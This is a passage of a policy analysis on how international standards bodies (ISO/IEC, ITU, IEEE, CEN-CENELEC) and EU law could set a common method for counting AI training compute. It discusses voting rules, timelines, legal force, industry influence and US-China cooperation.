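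The chair can find consensus and proceed even if some members maintain an objection. The later ballots are decided by counting votes. Thirty-five national bodies participate in JTC 1, the parent of the AI committee, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC Joint Technical Committee (JTC) 1, Information Technology*. If 35 participating members voted on a draft and no one else did, nine votes against would stop it, so neither the United States nor China could block it alone. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a government that dislikes a compute register for political reasons has to give technical objections for its vote to count.

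A technical specification can also contain requirements, but it skips the enquiry stage. Participating members vote on it in one eight-week ballot, and two-thirds of them must approve. It carries less authority because fewer countries vote. ISO and IEC also allow competing technical specifications, so two counting methods could give different official totals for the same model.

ISO and IEC also have a faster option for urgent market needs, the publicly available specification. A committee can adopt an outside organisation's published document after an eight-week ballot that needs only a simple majority of participating members. The specification can contain requirements, but it expires after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 document on measuring training compute, which Erben and colleagues built on, could be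 a starting point, though the largest developers would then have written the rules for counting their own compute.

National bodies and certain partner organisations can submit proposals, but developers cannot. Partner organisations must be non-profit, have members across a broad region and work by consensus. The consortium that Behrens and colleagues proposed could apply for partner status, then write drafts for ISO and IEC instead of competing with them.

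### Two years for guidance on training

The procedure took just under two years for TS 42112, the technical specification on efficient training. ISO/IEC registered the project on 18 June 2024. The draft was at the ballot stage by 26 February 2026, and ISO/IEC published the document on 4 June, two weeks before its due date. Drafting therefore took about 20 months, and the ballot and publication took just over three.

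This project ran on schedule, and its subject was fairly uncontroversial. If a national body proposed a counting standard in January 2027, members could approve the project that April and, working at the same pace, publish a technical specification in spring 2029.

If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, it would rise 16 to 25 times in the two years a committee might take to write such a document. Recent growth is harder to measure because many developers don't disclose how much compute they use for training, but the largest clusters give a rough indication. Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and by November 2026 Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. If the chips in Colossus were about as fast as H100s, capacity grew roughly 3.3-fold a year, or 11-fold in two years. Developers don't necessarily use a whole cluster for one training run, so training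 compute may have grown at a different rate.

At any of these rates, a threshold in the first draft would be badly out of date by publication, while a formula for counting operations would not. ISO and IEC let a committee ask the technical management board, which oversees all committees, to appoint a maintenance agency with authority to update the parts of a document that change often. Such an agency could keep the twice-yearly list of thresholds suggested earlier. The committee would have to ask early, because the board has to decide before publication.

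### Cihon's case for standards

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) argues for using existing standards bodies to coordinate AI development, because they have experience bringing experts to agreement and because governments and companies already spread these bodies' standards around the world. Laboratories that publicly commit to the same standard also learn something about each other's practices without having to publish their models.

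His argument depends on why a company would follow a standard. Some standards benefit everyone who adopts them, such as those that let different makes of phone call each other. Others, such as pollution limits, burden a company to benefit outsiders, so the company gains by ignoring them unless someone enforces them.

A common counting method is mostly of the first kind, because it would let customers add up usage reports from several providers. But a developer just above a threshold would still prefer a method that gives a lower total. A rule on when to stop a training run is clearly of the second kind. Cihon expected safety standards for basic research to be especially difficult, because research is far removed from any sale in which a customer could demand compliance. Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral pause commitments supports this expectation.

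Cihon's main example of a costly standard that spread anyway is ISO 14001, on environmental management. In 2017, organisations in 171 countries held more than 360,000 certificates, although certification can cost over $100,000 per site. He concedes that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems. ISO 14001 is also an imperfect precedent for compute, since only a handful of companies train the largest models. If one of them refused to adopt a compute standard, the standard would not cover a large share of the risk.

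In 2019, Cihon warned that leading AI laboratories that shared concerns about the risks were "conspicuously absent" from standards work. They are now involved in at least one related effort, the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI has explained how its safety work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but Meta refused to sign it in July 2025 (UGGC Avocats, *AI Act*).

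Cooperating with a regulator's code is different from writing international standards, though. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the laboratories now contribute at ISO and IEC, because working group members, whom ISO describes as independent experts, take part as individuals, and only countries vote. Cihon's advice that laboratories should hire or train people for this work still applies. The laboratories have the operating records that drafters of a compute standard need.

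### Comparing seven routes

| Route | Speed | Who votes | Leading developers | China | Confidential data | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | 2 years for TS 42112; usually up to 3 to reach the final ballot on an international standard | National bodies | Experts nominated by national bodies | Votes | No special access | National laws, WTO rules, procurement, contracts |
| ITU | Several documents on compute networks since 2025 | Member states | Mostly telecoms companies in the compute series | Votes; Chinese organisations led Y.2501 | No special access | National laws, contracts |
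| IEEE | Over 18 months for its standard on fail-safe AI | Individuals or member organisations | Can join directly | Can take part | No special access | Mainly procurement and contracts |
| CEN-CENELEC | 3 years and 5 months from request to first usable AI Act standard | European national bodies | Experts nominated by national bodies | No vote | No special access | Presumption of conformity in the EU |
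| Code of practice | Ready 11 months after the AI Act entered into force | No ballot; experts write, the Commission endorses | Can contribute and sign | No formal role | The AI Office can request it | Helps to show compliance |
| AI safety institutes | Can publish methods without a ballot | No formal standards procedure | Cooperate under voluntary agreements | Not a founding member of the network | Some, by agreement | None of their own |
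| New consortium | Unknown, and it has to be founded first | Its members | Depends on its rules | Depends on whether it joins | Whatever members agree to share | Whatever members enact |

Cihon prefers ISO and IEC to IEEE because governments have more influence in ISO and IEC and more often write their standards into law. He found no comparable legal mandates for IEEE standards. But individual engineers can contribute to IEEE more easily, so it could suit a narrow technical task such as measuring utilisation.

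A standard on training runs would fit awkwardly in ITU's compute series, which covers scheduling jobs on networks. The companies that train the largest models have had little visible part in the series.

Government AI safety institutes that test models before release have the access that standards bodies lack. An international network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the EU but not China. The network can compare test methods but cannot issue a formal standard.

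ISO and IEC circulate each committee draft to every participating member and observer, so no laboratory would put trade secrets in one. An institute could collect confidential figures from laboratories and publish only a range. For example, Denain and Wu had to assume utilisation between 1 and 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. If institutes narrowed that range using real logs, national bodies could put the result into an ISO/IEC draft without naming any company.

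A new consortium could set its own rules for access to confidential data, but it would first need members, money and staff. ISO and IEC are therefore the better choice for the counting method, where broad agreement matters more than secrecy. A public authority is needed for inspections and reports on individual clusters, because a standards committee cannot demand them.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

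In the EU, the strongest link between a standard and the law is the presumption of conformity. The European Commission asks a European standards body for a standard that covers particular legal duties. The Commission then checks the finished text and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a company following this "harmonised" standard meets those duties. As the Commission explains, it is up to the authorities to prove otherwise.

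If a harmonised standard covered the training compute that developers must document, a developer that followed it would no longer have to defend its choice of method. The AI Office could still show that the developer had entered false chip-hour figures.

An international standard does not gain this status automatically. CEN adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the AI Act requires, so it requested a separate standard, EN 18286. Drafters of a compute standard could reduce the risk of a similar mismatch by using the AI Act's definitions where possible and adding an annex that matches each clause to a legal duty.

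Trade law is a weaker way to get a standard adopted. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member states to base their technical rules on international standards where these exist and are effective and appropriate. Other states can challenge older national rules that differ from a new standard, but formal disputes are rare. Cihon cites WTO figures from 2015 of about 25,000 notices of national measures, 473 concerns and 6 disputes.

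The WTO agreement covers products and their related processes. It could help spread a standard for power meters or secure counters on chips, but Cihon concludes that it does not cover fundamental AI research. It probably would not cover a rule on when to stop a training run either. States may also depart from international standards to address urgent safety or national security problems, and governments would readily cite such problems for advanced AI. The WTO also expects international standards to come from an open and impartial process, so a closed group of allies might struggle to get its standard recognised.

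Governments can also make a standard a condition of sale. In US defence procurement, a project manager can cite a standard in the request for bids, write it into the contract and use it to judge the supplier's work. A ministry buying a language model could similarly ask for a compute total calculated using a named standard. This would not affect a laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use.

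A compute provider can require laboratories that rent its chips to follow the standard by including a contract clause such as "The customer shall calculate training compute under the named standard and report the total within 30 days of completing a run." Insurers could charge less to developers that comply. If a developer owns its chips, governments would need to require compliance through a law or conditions on chip sales.

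A standard adopted in one large market can also spread to others. Cihon gives the example of the chemical company DuPont, which faced US rules on ozone-depleting chemicals and then lobbied for a global ban so that its competitors would face the same limits. A developer already subject to European and Californian rules has a similar reason to want its rivals to face them too.

### Europe's delay for general-purpose models

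The EU has not yet used its strongest tool, a formal request for standards, for the models that require the most compute. In November 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice before requesting standards for general-purpose models. Companies might therefore lack legal certainty until at least 2030. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the Commission had still not made a request.

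The Commission presents the Code as a practical alternative. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that independent experts wrote the Code in a process with nearly 1,000 participants. UGGC Avocats states that signing it brings a presumption of compliance, but European Parliament Research and the Commission say that only harmonised standards do so.

The EU's experience with standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, supports the 2030 estimate. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the legal duties for these systems. A government that makes its compute rules depend on an unfinished standard could face the same problem.

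In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, and allowed drafts with enough support at the enquiry stage to skip the final vote. They adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. The others were still in development that month.

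EN 18286 took three years and five months from request to legal effect. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models now, the same pace would bring it into use around May 2030.

That October, the Commission also proposed a reform that would cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, it would let standards bodies other than the three official European ones contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Companies could also use interim results and some outside specifications to help show compliance. An ISO/IEC specification on counting compute might benefit, but the European Parliament and the Council must first approve the reform, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026).

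The counting method should not be delayed, because developers already have to report totals. Waiting has some advantages, since the Commission can revise its guidelines on counting compute much faster than a committee could revise a standard, and experience with the Code will show which rules work. To avoid a delay, the Commission could set a method itself under Article 53(5) and later replace it with an international one.

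### Industry influence and public legitimacy

Standards bodies rely on experts, and many of the people who understand large training runs work for the companies that would have to follow the rules. Their expertise makes a good standard possible, but it also gives their employers influence over it. Cihon acknowledges that technical arguments can support several versions of a standard, each with different winners. The two rules for counting synthetic data are an example.

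Similar worries have led to a complaint about Europe's AI standards. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it raised questions about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

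The measures that sped up the European drafts make this harder. A small drafting group works faster than a large committee but includes fewer points of view. CEN and CENELEC still hold a public enquiry on each draft, but if they skip the final vote, they don't address the comments until the next version. In a compute standard, a rule that left out a large category of operations could remain in force until then.

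Drafters could limit industry influence by publishing each expert's employer and funding, and by requiring a written reason for every category of compute that a counting rule excludes. Legislatures or regulators should choose the thresholds, since these determine who the duties apply to. If a maintenance agency kept the list, it could record their decisions without setting thresholds itself.

Wide international participation is also difficult. ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed 25 participating countries at its meeting in São Paulo in May 2026. Twelve were in western or northern Europe. Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries, and Brazil the only Latin American one. Many of the countries with the least compute would therefore have little say in a standard on how to distribute it. A fund for shared compute could pay for their experts to attend.

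People may also have to pay to read a standard that affects them. DIN charges at least €114.50 for ISO/IEC TS 42112. The proposed EU reform would guarantee free access to standards developed under EU law, in line with rulings by the European Court of Justice. Any government that makes a compute standard compulsory should also guarantee free access to it.

### Working with both the United States and China

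ISO and IEC are among the few forums where the United States and China already write technical standards together. ANSI, the U.S. member of ISO, runs the secretariat of their joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, which held its November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, China. The United States and China each have one vote, as do smaller members such as Luxembourg.

Cihon found that both governments wanted international AI standards but also had an incentive to keep them close to their own national standards. Drafters could start by comparing the methods from China's 12 national compute projects with the European methods on a few published training runs. If the totals agreed, the standard could accept either method.

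Customer checks would be much harder to agree on because the US remote-access rule is likely to cause distrust. Putting them in a separate standard would prevent this dispute from delaying the counting method.

Export controls could also restrict what engineers may say in a working group. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology made public through papers or open-source releases. A Chinese engineer might therefore be free to discuss a published design but have to register before sharing unpublished details of how a cluster connects its chips. The United States faced a similar problem after it restricted trade with Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 it made an exception for work in standards bodies. China could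 add a similar exception to its final list.

A committee could probably agree on how to count compute even without an exception, because neither counting method requires details of a chip's internal design. Agreeing on secure counters would be harder, because engineers would have to discuss those details.
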